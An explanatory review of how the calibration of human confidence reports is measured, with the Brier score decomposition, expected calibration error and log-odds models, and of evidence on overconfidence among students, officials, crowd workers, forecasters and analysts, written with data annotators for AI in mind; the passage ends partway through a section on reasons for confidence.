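# Calibration of human confidence reports: known biases, and whether annotators can be trained out of them

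## What a confidence report is and how its calibration is measured

A confidence report is a person's stated probability that an answer, label or statement is correct. Weather forecasters issue these probabilities every day, psychologists have collected them in experiments for decades, and annotators (people, often recruited online, who label data for training or testing AI systems) can add them to their labels. Suppose an annotator judges whether the cell in each of 100 blood cell images is a sign of cancer, reports 90% confidence every time, and gets 70 right. The labels may still be useful, but the reported confidence is 20 percentage points too high, and anyone who uses it to decide which images need a second look will check too few.

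These reports lack calibration, the match between each stated probability and the share of cases given that probability that prove true. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the experiments, defines it over the long run. Of all the statements to which a person gives a probability of 80%, 80% should be true. The person is overconfident if only 70% are true and underconfident if 95% are.

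No single report can fail this test. A person who gives a statement a 70% chance and then learns that it is false has made no mistake, since three in ten such statements should be false. There is also no "correct" probability to check the number against. But if the same person gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, the reports are clearly miscalibrated. Between these extremes, we have to rule out luck. A perfectly calibrated annotator who says "90%" ten times will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so seven out of ten is weak evidence of miscalibration. The same annotator would almost never get only 70 out of 100 right.

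### Three ways of asking

Most of the research uses one of three tasks. In the half-range task, a person chooses between two answers and then states a probability from 50 to 100% that the choice is right. A stock example is whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Reports below 50% make no sense here, because anyone who thought the chosen answer less likely than the other would switch. (With more than two answers the floor drops, to 25% for four.)

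In the full-range task, the experimenter fixes the statement and the person gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is true. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, asked 300 novices for the probability that a white blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that points to cancer when there are too many of them. A report of 10% amounts to 90% confidence that the cell is not a blast, so an analyst can convert full-range reports into half-range ones by subtracting any report below 50% from 100%. Converting half-range reports into full-range ones also requires knowing which answer the person chose.

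The third task asks for a range. The person names, for instance, one value that the true figure has only a 1% chance of falling below and another that it has only a 1% chance of exceeding. The range should therefore contain the true figure 98% of the time. Researchers count the "surprises", the true values that fall outside the range, which should make up 2% of cases. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, they typically made up 20 to 50%. Researchers also check whether the range between a person's 25% and 75% points contains half of the true values. This task is more like the others than it looks, since a question about the population of Brazil can always be turned into a statement, such as that it exceeds 85 million.

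### The calibration curve and the average bias

Researchers usually plot calibration on half-range and full-range tasks as a curve. They collect many reports on items with known answers, group the reports by confidence level (60 to 69%, for example), and plot the share of true cases in each group against the group's average report. With perfect calibration, every point falls on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the reports were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

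The simplest summary is the average bias, which is the mean report minus the overall share of true cases. For the annotator at the start, it is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A positive figure in the half-range task means overconfidence. In the full-range task, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose someone says 90% for half of the cells and 10% for the other half, when 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are blasts. The mean report and the share of blasts are both 50%, so the bias is zero, even though every report is twenty points too extreme. Researchers call this over-extremity, meaning that the reported probabilities are closer to 0% and 100% than the person's knowledge warrants.

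"Overconfidence" has other meanings too, and they're easy to confuse. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) sorted the empirical studies that used the word and found three meanings.

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes that he got five questions right on a ten-question quiz, and got three, has overestimated his score. About 64% of the studies dealt with this.
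- Overplacement is rating oneself too highly against other people, like a student who thinks she came top when half of the class beat her. This accounted for about 5%.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. It shows up most plainly in the range task, where ranges that people call 90% certain contain the answer less than half of the time. About 31% of the studies examined it.

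A person can show one of these without the others. Moore and Healy imagine a hundred students who are each at least 90% sure they scored below five on a quiz, when twenty of them scored above five. These students are too sure that they did badly.

Confidence reports about single items can't separate overestimation from overprecision, and about three-quarters of the overestimation studies relied on such reports. Someone who is too sure of having picked the right answer both overestimates their performance and holds too precise a belief. Someone who was too sure of having picked the wrong answer would show overprecision without overestimation, but people don't choose answers they believe are wrong. Asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, a person who is nearly certain it isn't a precious stone will pick "liqueur". Moore and Healy avoid this problem by asking people about their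 score on a whole set of questions. Annotators normally report confidence one item at a time, so when their reports are too high, the figures alone can't show whether overestimation or overprecision is responsible.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The average bias and the curve both leave out something that matters at least as much as calibration, namely whether the reports separate the true cases from the false ones. The Brier score covers both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

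Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (report − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

In 1973 Allan Murphy, who worked on weather forecasts, split the score into three parts. Group together all reports that state the same probability p. Let n be the number of reports in a group, q the share of them that prove true, N the number of all reports, and q̄ the share of all cases that prove true. Then

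Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

where

- uncertainty = q̄ · (1 − q̄)
- resolution = Σ (n/N) · (q − q̄)²
- calibration error = Σ (n/N) · (p − q)²

Murphy called the calibration error "reliability", and much of the literature still uses that name. This is confusing because a high reliability then means poor calibration.

Suppose an annotator labels a hundred images, reporting a confidence of 0.9 on fifty of them and 0.6 on the other fifty. If 35 labels in the first group and 30 in the second are correct, the share correct is 70% in the 0.9 group, 60% in the 0.6 group and 65% overall.

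- Uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275.
- Resolution is ½ × (0.70 − 0.65)² + ½ × (0.60 − 0.65)² = 0.0025.
- Calibration error is ½ × (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0.02.

The Brier score is therefore 0.2275 − 0.0025 + 0.02 = 0.245. Averaging the hundred squared differences directly gives the same number.

A second annotator gets the same images right and wrong but always reports 0.65, the overall share correct. These reports are perfectly calibrated, since 65% of the labels are correct. Their Brier score is better than the first annotator's, even though their resolution is zero because they are useless for telling a good label from a bad one.

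| Reports | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as stated | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.0200 | 0.2450 |
| 0.65 every time | 0.2275 | 0 | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 0.9 changed to 0.7, 0.6 kept | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.2250 |

The bottom row shows why the first annotator is preferable to the second. The first annotator knows a little about which labels are safer, and that knowledge becomes useful once somebody replaces each 0.9 with 0.7. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, make the general point that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but can't improve resolution. For anyone who collects confidence reports in bulk, resolution is therefore harder to obtain than calibration.

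It also means that a training programme that rewards calibration alone gives people an incentive to cheat, perhaps without noticing. They can report the base rate, the overall share of true cases, for every item and appear very well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that trainers show people all the parts of the score.

The uncertainty part of the Brier score means different things in different tasks. In the full-range task it depends only on how common the true cases are. In the experiment by Hegeman and colleagues, where half of the cells were blasts, it was 0.25 for everybody. In the half-range task it depends on how often the person picks the right answer, so it partly measures knowledge. It is 0.0475 for an annotator who is right 95% of the time and 0.2275 for one who is right 65% of the time. Brier scores from different people or different sets of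 images can therefore differ because of uncertainty alone.

Resolution is also only a summary, so when two annotators tie on both calibration and resolution, which one is the better source still depends on what the reports are for. Hegeman and colleagues construct two perfectly calibrated sources with the same resolution, one-twelfth. Source A gives 50% in two-thirds of cases and otherwise 0 or 100%. Source B gives about 21% half of the time and about 79% the other half. If a doctor should act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 25%, A has the higher value (0.292 against 0.269 on their measure). If the threshold is 50%, B does (0.144 against 0.083).

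Machine-learning researchers more often use the expected calibration error. It takes the gap between average report and share correct in each group, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps by group size:

expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) · |mean report − share true|

In the worked case, the expected calibration error is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. Murphy's term squares the gaps, so it gives more weight to large ones. If the annotator had been ten points too high on all hundred images instead of twenty points too high on fifty, the expected calibration error would still be 0.10, but Murphy's term would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Neither measure shows the direction of the error, so it makes sense to report the average bias as well.

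### Bins and small samples

All of this assumes groups of reports that give the same confidence value. In practice, people give many different values, so the analyst has to pool nearby ones into bins. The result depends on how the bins are chosen, sometimes heavily.

Wide bins let errors in opposite directions cancel. If the worked case is changed so that 40 of the fifty 0.6 reports are correct, the annotator is twenty points too high at 0.9 and twenty points too low at 0.6, and the expected calibration error is 0.20. If all hundred reports go in one bin, the mean report and the share correct are both 75%, so the calculated error is zero.

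Narrow bins have the opposite problem. In the extreme case, every report is a different number, so each bin holds one report and its "share true" is either 0 or 1. The calibration error then equals the whole Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, so the split contains no information.

Even short of that extreme, narrow bins give noisy estimates. If a perfectly calibrated person makes ten reports of 70%, the share that turn out correct will differ from 70% by eleven points on average, just by chance. Both calibration measures count differences in either direction as error, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. With a hundred reports in five bins, a perfectly calibrated annotator will show a squared calibration error of around 0.01, half that of the plainly overconfident annotator in the worked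 case. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed that the standard split overestimates calibration error and underestimates uncertainty, and that no version of the split is completely unbiased.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the distortion by simulation. They built a perfectly calibrated artificial source, drew samples of 200 reports from it, and computed the expected calibration error with fifteen bins of equal width, the most common method in machine learning. Over a million repetitions, the measured error was systematically large, although the true error was zero. The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated sources, which would make it hard to show that training has made people calibrated. Bins with equal numbers of reports worked better than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. The simulated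 reports imitated an image classifier, but the arithmetic is the same for people.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the trade-off in choosing the number of bins for a relative of the range task, in which a source states a whole distribution for each quantity and the analyst checks where the true value falls in it. Once the bins are fine enough to reveal the miscalibration, the signal weakens with the square root of the number of bins. In his example, with 5,000 observations and an error that oscillates fifty times across the scale, a tester can use about 300 bins. Human calibration curves are much smoother and human samples much smaller, so a handful of bins is usually sensible; Hegeman and colleagues used five.

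Human confidence reports are also harder to bin because people round them. Most reports are multiples of 5 or 10%, where bins tend to have their edges, and putting "20%" in the bin below or the bin above can change the result. Hegeman and colleagues computed everything both ways and took the average.

Pooling answers from many people enlarges the sample, but the results can mislead. If many people answer the same few questions, one deceptive item, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or to Bolivia, can make a whole group look overconfident. A pooled curve can also hide that some people are overconfident and others underconfident. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, warn that pooled frequencies can be unstable and can mix up the effects of different variables. They recommend estimating the true frequencies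 with a statistical model.

### The linear-in-log-odds model

Some assumption about the shape of the curve is hard to avoid anyway. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can guarantee a good estimate of the squared calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions. A mild one is that the curve never falls, so that higher reports go with higher shares of true cases. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) lists isotonic regression, which fits the best curve of that kind, as a more stable alternative to bins. For human reports, a common choice is stronger and has only two parameters. This is the linear-in-log-odds model:

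logit(true frequency) = α · logit(report) + β

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. The reports are perfectly calibrated when α = 1 and β = 0.

The slope α measures extremity. Reports are too extreme when α is below 1 and not extreme enough when it is above 1. *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to crowd annotators' reports and gives the example of α = 2, where a stated 80% corresponds to a true frequency of about 94%. The intercept β measures a general tilt towards one answer. If β is positive, the true frequencies are higher than the reports suggest at every level, and if it is negative, they are lower.

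Before they had seen any help from an AI system, the novices of Hegeman and colleagues had an average α of about 0.29. What that does to a report of 90% takes three steps to work out, setting β to 0:

1. The odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the logit is ln 9 ≈ 2.20.
2. Multiplying by 0.29 gives 0.64.
3. Turning that back into a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.64) ≈ 0.65.

A cell that these novices called 90% likely to be a blast was a blast about 65% of the time. On the same curve, a report of 60% corresponds to an actual frequency of 53%, and a report of 99% to 79%. Their β was small, between 0.07 and 0.13 in the three groups, so a report of 50% corresponds to a frequency of 52 or 53%.

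α depends on both the probabilities people choose and how much they know, so a low α doesn't only reflect how they express confidence. If two annotators use exactly the same mix of probabilities, the one who is better at telling the cells apart will have the higher α. At α = 0 the reports carry no information about the cells, and below 0 higher reported probabilities go with lower actual ones. The model doesn't work for reports of 0% or 100%, where the odds are zero or infinite, so analysts move these reports slightly inwards before fitting the curve, for instance to 0.1% and 99.9%.

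A computer program from 1971 already adjusted probabilities on the log-odds scale, but it could only shift them all in the same direction, so it couldn't describe a calibration curve that crosses the diagonal. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported adding a slope for that reason. They hoped that fitting two numbers instead of a whole curve would reduce the data needed per person. In their first simulations, however, someone who said 20% when 35% would be right and 80% when 70% would be right had up to a one in two chance of appearing perfectly calibrated on a 100-item test.

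Short sessions make training difficult because a trainer who gives feedback after one may tell overconfident trainees that they are underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues reckoned on 100 to 200 items per session, which over eight sessions comes to 800 to 1,600 questions per person.

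## Overconfidence and underconfidence in the main experiments

People who answer general-knowledge questions are usually more confident than their accuracy justifies. In 1973, Hazard and Peterson gave forty members of the armed forces studying at the Defense Intelligence School fifty two-choice questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. The students answered in the half-range format and were substantially overconfident. Stating odds instead of probabilities didn't reduce their overconfidence. Sarah Lichtenstein later put the same questions to 19 employees of the Oregon Research Institute, and Phillips and Wright tried different ones on British undergraduates. Lichtenstein and colleagues plotted these results on one chart, and the curves were very similar even though the groups were so different.

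Overconfidence also occurs in professional judgments. In 1962, Oskamp showed people 200 personality-test profiles of men in a veterans' hospital and asked whether each man was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. Undergraduates got 70% right, with an average confidence of 78%. Trainee and experienced clinical psychologists were also overconfident, though less so.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested people on two nearly impossible tasks. One group looked at small sketches and judged whether a European or an Asian child had drawn each one. Another studied stock charts and predicted whether each share would be up or down three weeks later. The groups got 53% and 47% right, respectively, which is close to chance, and they were no more accurate when they reported high confidence than when they reported low confidence.

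In a survey by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that applies behavioural science to policy, about one in five respondents were well calibrated, with an average confidence within five percentage points of their share of correct answers. Among the rest, overconfident respondents outnumbered underconfident ones by almost five to one.

### Answers that people call certain

Overconfidence is easiest to see at the top of the scale, where a calibrated person should almost never be wrong. In one experiment in *Knowing with certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose the more frequent of two causes of death and state the odds that they were right. Odds have no upper limit, so people could express extreme confidence, and many did. Odds of 100 to 1 amount to a probability of 99%, but only 73% of the answers with those odds were right. At 1,000 to 1,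 about 81% were right. Between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, people still got 10 to 15% of the answers wrong. In a further experiment, careful instruction about what odds mean did not eliminate the overconfidence.

How often people are right when they say they are certain depends heavily on the subject. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a study by Sieber in which twenty students spread probabilities over the four answers to each question in a classroom exam. In 77% of their responses they put all the probability on one answer, and 98.7% of those answers were right. In a study by Staël von Holstein, people spread probabilities over five bands in which a share price might end up. They seem to have understood that this was difficult, since they put all the probability on one band in only 40 of 7,896 cases, but they were right in just 12 of those 40. When respondents in the BIT survey were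 completely sure, they were right 85% of the time.

### The hard–easy effect

People are typically overconfident on hard questions. Their overconfidence shrinks as the questions get easier and often turns into underconfidence on very easy ones, a pattern called the hard–easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, put the usual switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% correct for questions with two answer choices, although they argue that much of the effect is a statistical artefact.

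Two of the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues review give both the share of correct answers and average confidence at different levels of difficulty. One is Oskamp's study of personality profiles. The other tested fifty psychology graduate students on general knowledge. The researchers then separated the students with the best scores from those with the worst, and the questions that the most people got right from those that the fewest did.

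| Judges and items | Share correct | Mean report | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best graduate students, hard questions | 69% | 71% | +2 |
| Undergraduates, all personality profiles | 70% | 78% | +8 |
| Worst graduate students, easy questions | 85% | 82% | −3 |
| All of Oskamp's judges, easy profiles | 87% | 83% | −4 |

The gaps were larger at the extremes. The best graduate students were clearly underconfident on the easy questions, reporting 86% confidence on average, and the worst students were clearly overconfident on the hard ones, still reporting 68%.

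People notice when a test is harder, but their confidence changes less than their accuracy. Across 16 experiments and parts of experiments by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, the correlation between the average confidence report and the share of correct answers was 0.91. But the share correct ranged from 43 to 92%, a spread of 49 points, while the average report ranged from 65 to 86%, a spread of 21. To be calibrated on a hard test, a person has to say "50%" and "60%" most of the time and hardly ever "100%", and few people change their answers that much from one test to another.

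The effect may come from mixing hard and easy questions in one test, since people might settle on a level of confidence that suits the whole test and fail to adjust it for single questions. To check this, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave one new group of 48 people a test of fifty hard questions and another of 45 people a test of fifty easy ones. The calibration curves were essentially the same as before.

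The effect also appears outside general knowledge, in a listening task. In 1960, Clarke had five listeners identify words through noise and rate their confidence. They had completed twelve practice tests of 75 items each, scoring themselves after each one, and on average they looked well calibrated. But Clarke's word-by-word analysis showed that they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clear ones. Practice had made their average confidence right for the mix of words they heard, but not for each kind of word.

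For this reason, Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that a trainer might have to work on hard and easy tasks separately for the training to carry over. A simple rule of thumb has the same weakness, because an annotator who learns on difficult images to take ten points off every report will be more underconfident than before on easy ones.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that knowing a field well did not help psychology graduate students judge which of their answers to trust. They asked the students fifty questions about psychology and fifty about other things. The students found the two halves equally hard, getting 76% right on each, and their calibration was the same on both.

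Underconfidence can also appear across the whole scale. In 1957, Adams showed ten people forty words, each ten times in a row under increasingly bright light. After each showing, they wrote down the word they thought they had seen and how sure they were. Their confidence was far too low at every level. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people reported low confidence because they knew they would see the same word again, and warn that the ten judgments of each word depend heavily on one another.

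### A survey of national security officials

Most of these studies are small, and their subjects had no particular reason to be good at judging uncertainty. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested 1,894 national security officials, who do have such a reason. He surveyed them at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. About three-quarters were military officers and the rest civilians. Between 2015 and 2023 they made 63,130 assessments, which Friedman describes as by far the largest public collection of probability estimates from people in this line of work. In most of the nineteen cohorts, more than 90% of those invited took part, so the results are unlikely to come from an unusual group of volunteers.

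Each official used the full-range format to give the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned current facts, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

The officials were badly overconfident. When they gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time (58% according to the article's introduction). When they gave a statement a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. When they said 0% or 100%, which they did 6,835 times, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, as were soldiers and civilians, and men and women.

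The mean Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always saying 50%. Sixteen per cent did worse than the expected score from picking probabilities at random.

People with some knowledge can score worse than people with none if their ratings are too extreme. Of the statements that the officials rated at 90%, 57% were true and carried a penalty of 0.01 each, while 43% were false and carried a penalty of 0.81 each. The average penalty was 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.354, well above the 0.250 they would have received for answering 50%. If they had answered 57%, it would have been 0.245. The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated at 90% were true nearly twice as often as those they rated at 10%, but their extreme ratings raised their penalty by more than their knowledge lowered it. Friedman calculates that 96%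 of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

Fitting the linear-in-log-odds model to the figures for 90% and 10% gives a slope of about 0.24 and an intercept of about −0.24. On this curve, statements rated at 95% would be true 61% of the time, and the observed figure was 62%. The slope is close to the 0.29 for novices judging blood cells in the experiment by Hegeman and colleagues. The intercept is more unusual and reflects a tilt towards "true", so statements rated at 50% would be true only about 44% of the time.

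Crowd workers did about as badly. Friedman compares the officials with 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They took the same survey as one of the War College cohorts. Statements that the crowd workers rated at 80% were true 55% of the time, the same as for the officials. Statements they rated at 95% were also true 55% of the time, against 62% for the officials, so the crowd workers' higher reports carried no extra information at this end of the scale. Many annotators come from similar websites, so their untrained reports may be similarly overconfident on hard questions of fact, though they may do better at labelling images or text than on a quiz on world affairs. Volunteers in a large forecasting tournament were much less overconfident and were right 75% and 85% of the time at the same two levels, but they were answering different questions.

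#### Opposite statements and words instead of numbers

This tilt could be an accident of the questions. If a researcher happens to write many plausible but false statements, the answers will look biased even if the people aren't. Friedman therefore wrote some questions in two opposite versions and gave each official one at random. For example, some officials gave the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others gave the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

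So on average, people thought whichever version they saw was about five points too likely. Friedman suggests two explanations. It may be easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or people may tend to agree with what a survey puts to them. His experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but because he chose the version at random, it shows that the wording matters. Asking "Is this cell a blast?" rather than "Is this cell normal?" might therefore shift an annotator's probabilities, although Friedman didn't test images.

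The percentage scale is unlikely to have created the overconfidence, even if officials seldom use percentages at work. In four waves of the survey, a random subset instead used the official vocabulary of US intelligence, which runs from "remote" to "almost certainly", and gave 13,480 judgments. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and statements they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. They were again overconfident, and again made more errors when they believed a statement than when they rejected it. Because the words have no exact numerical values, the comparison can't show whether the bias was equally large in both formats.

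The survey also included 2,546 forecasts, for example about whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The officials were even more overconfident about these than about facts. However, the forecasts may have been harder than the factual questions, so this doesn't show that forecasting itself makes people more overconfident.

#### The limits of a quick survey

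Friedman presents these results as a test of intuition, because the officials couldn't look anything up or consult colleagues, and they put less effort into a survey than into a real decision. He argues that intuition still matters, since people anchor later judgments on their first impressions and often have to decide quickly.

Friedman chose the questions, and Brier scores worse than 0.250 suggest that many were hard for the people answering them. We would expect a good deal of overconfidence on such a test from the hard–easy effect alone, so we shouldn't treat the 33-point gap at 90% as a fixed property of officials or crowd workers. Some of the officials had first read a two-minute warning about overconfidence, which made them more cautious. The pooled results would probably have been slightly worse without it.

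### Weather forecasters, bridge players and intelligence analysts

Three groups of experts have done much better on judgments that belong to their own work.

Weather forecasters have the longest record. In 1906, W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 predictions he had labelled by degree of confidence. Those he had called almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, those of normal probability 93.8%, and the doubtful ones 78.7%. He could clearly tell his safer predictions from the others, but the results don't test calibration because he didn't state percentages in advance.

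Early forecasts in percentages were less well calibrated. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts of rain or snow, and their probabilities were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that the public forgives a forecast of rain that doesn't come more readily than rain that wasn't forecast. By 1967 and 1968, the US Weather Bureau's forecasts were far better calibrated. The average calibration error was three percentage points in one set of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, and five points in forecasts for a later period. Allan Murphy attributed the improvement to forecasters' experience with probabilities and to the fact that they made these forecasts on the job, whereas some of the earlier ones came from experiments.

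Even good forecasters can look miscalibrated if nobody has settled what they are predicting. In Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether "precipitation" included a trace, meaning less than a hundredth of an inch. Forecasts for the next six hours were very well calibrated if traces counted but too high if they didn't, while forecasts for twelve hours were too low if traces counted and very well calibrated if they didn't. Similarly, an annotator who judges their own uncertainty well can look miscalibrated if they understand a category differently from the person who made the answer key.

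In bridge, two pairs of players hold an auction that sets the contract, the minimum number of rounds one player must then win. Keren (1987), in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge*, asked players how likely the contract was to succeed. The experts' probabilities matched the results almost perfectly, while amateurs were overconfident.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the task with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. The players wrote their predictions on private cards at the end of the auction, 2,318 in all. About 75% of the contracts they considered certain or almost certain succeeded, but so did about 40% of those they considered impossible or very unlikely.

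The intelligence analysts, by contrast, were underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. A typical forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. The numerical probabilities appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Outside experts later judged whether each event had happened.

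The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. The uncertainty component of that score was 0.240, so the good result doesn't come from predicting things that almost always or almost never happen. Resolution was 0.182, about three-quarters of the maximum possible, and the calibration error was 0.016. That error came mainly from underconfidence, which averaged about eight percentage points, so the analysts could have moved most of their forecasts closer to 0 or 100%.

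The analysts may have been underconfident because the forecasts were easy, since the hard–easy effect predicts underconfidence on easy questions. Mandel and Barnes reject this explanation because the forecasts that their coders rated as harder showed more underconfidence, with a median of about eleven points against four for the easier ones, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. This doesn't completely rule out the explanation, because the analysts separated events from non-events very well even on the harder forecasts, which may therefore have been fairly easy by the standards of a laboratory test.

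Mandel and Barnes left out two kinds of forecasts, which could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities were too vague to score clearly, and 16% of the unconditional forecasts had no numerical probability. When the researchers counted unclear outcomes as partly or half true, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they instead gave the forecasts without numbers a probability of 50%, it rose to 0.097. Both scores are still good, so the exclusions can't explain the analysts' accuracy.

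### What the exceptions have in common

Prompt feedback can't by itself explain why weather forecasters and expert bridge players are well calibrated. Forecasters know by the next day whether it rained, and bridge players know within minutes whether the contract succeeded, but amateur bridge players find out just as quickly and are poorly calibrated. The Canadian analysts did well without any systematic feedback on their forecasts.

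Repetition doesn't explain the cases any better. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain again and again, and experienced bridge players have seen thousands of similar deals, but the analysts were forecasting a wide range of unique political events.

Mandel and Barnes lean towards accountability as the explanation. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager, who had the final say, and they knew that a mistake on an important question could have serious consequences. They were more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Experiments on other kinds of judgment have also found that people become less overconfident when they have to justify themselves. Still, accountability seems to explain caution better than calibration. It pushes people away from whichever error they would be blamed for, which can create a bias, as it did in the early rain forecasts.

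Some intelligence analysts have also been poorly calibrated, though they presumably had to answer for their work too. Friedman cites a study by Miller in which 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. In another study, Stastny and Lehner found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated as a whole.

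The Canadian analysts differed from Friedman's officials in many ways. They wrote their own statements about regions they knew well, with time to consult other experts, and a manager reviewed the result. The officials answered a stranger's questions alone and from memory. We can't tell from comparing the two groups which of these differences matters. Friedman's participants also told him they had never come across quantitative feedback on their probability judgments before, but the same was true of many participants in laboratory studies, and some of them did well.

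In a study by Fischhoff and Beyth, 150 Israeli students with no training in probability and no expertise in foreign affairs estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia. Their 1,921 estimates were remarkably well calibrated, apart from a dip at 70% and some errors at 0 and 100%. Lichtenstein and colleagues could not explain why the students were so well calibrated.

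Selection also complicates the comparison of experts with amateurs. People who misjudge their chances at bridge lose more often and may never become experts, so the experts could have been better calibrated from the start. None of the studies of experts randomly assigned people to years of feedback or to a demanding manager, so they cannot show that either causes good calibration.

There is somewhat better evidence that knowledge of the subject improves calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked two groups whether Europeans or Americans had written ten handwriting samples, chosen because they were difficult to judge. Both groups first studied ten similar samples, but only one group saw the writers' origins marked on them. That group got 71% right, against 51% for the other, and was much better calibrated, although it had not been taught anything about confidence. Greater knowledge may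 also explain part of the apparent talent of forecasters and bridge experts for judging uncertainty, because it makes the high probabilities they give more often justified.

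## Why confidence and accuracy come apart

A person goes through several steps to report "80%" confidence in an answer, and each can go wrong. *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report by the research company Perceptronics on three years of experiments for the US Navy, lists seven steps. A person reads the question, considers where it came from, searches memory, consults any other sources, settles on an answer, weighs the evidence for and against it, and turns the resulting feeling into a number or a phrase. The researchers had hoped to build a full theory on this list, but in the end they thought there were too many gaps to fill.

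Psychologists have looked for the cause of miscalibration mainly in how people search their memory, weigh evidence and turn their confidence into a number. Other researchers think people do all this fairly well, and that tricky questions or random error make them look worse calibrated than they are.

### Reasons for and against

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have picked. They analysed answers from 68 volunteers, who first answered ten two-choice questions in the usual half-range format. For another ten questions of similar difficulty, they had to write down every reason they could think of for and against each answer before choosing, and rate each reason's strength from 1 to 7. On the ordinary questions, average confidence was 9.1 points above the percentage of correct answers.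 When volunteers listed reasons, the gap fell to 2.8 points, and Murphy's calibration error fell from 0.022 to 0.005. The volunteers got no feedback on their performance, so they can't simply have learned to report lower confidence.

To check whether the extra work had simply made people more careful, Koriat and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 200 new volunteers chose an answer and then gave only one or two reasons. People who gave one reason for their answer stayed about as overconfident as before (9.8 points without the reason, 9.4 with it), so effort alone doesn't seem to help. People who gave one reason against their answer became better calibrated, with their error falling from 0.015 to 0.009. Their average overconfidence also fell, from 7.4 to 5.2 points, but that could be chance. They found the task hard, and 11 of the 66 people in this group wrote only or mostly supporting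 reasons. The main analysis left those 11 out, but the improvement held when they were included.

However, people who gave one supporting and one contrary reason showed no clear improvement, perhaps because their contrary reasons often only qualified the supporting ones.

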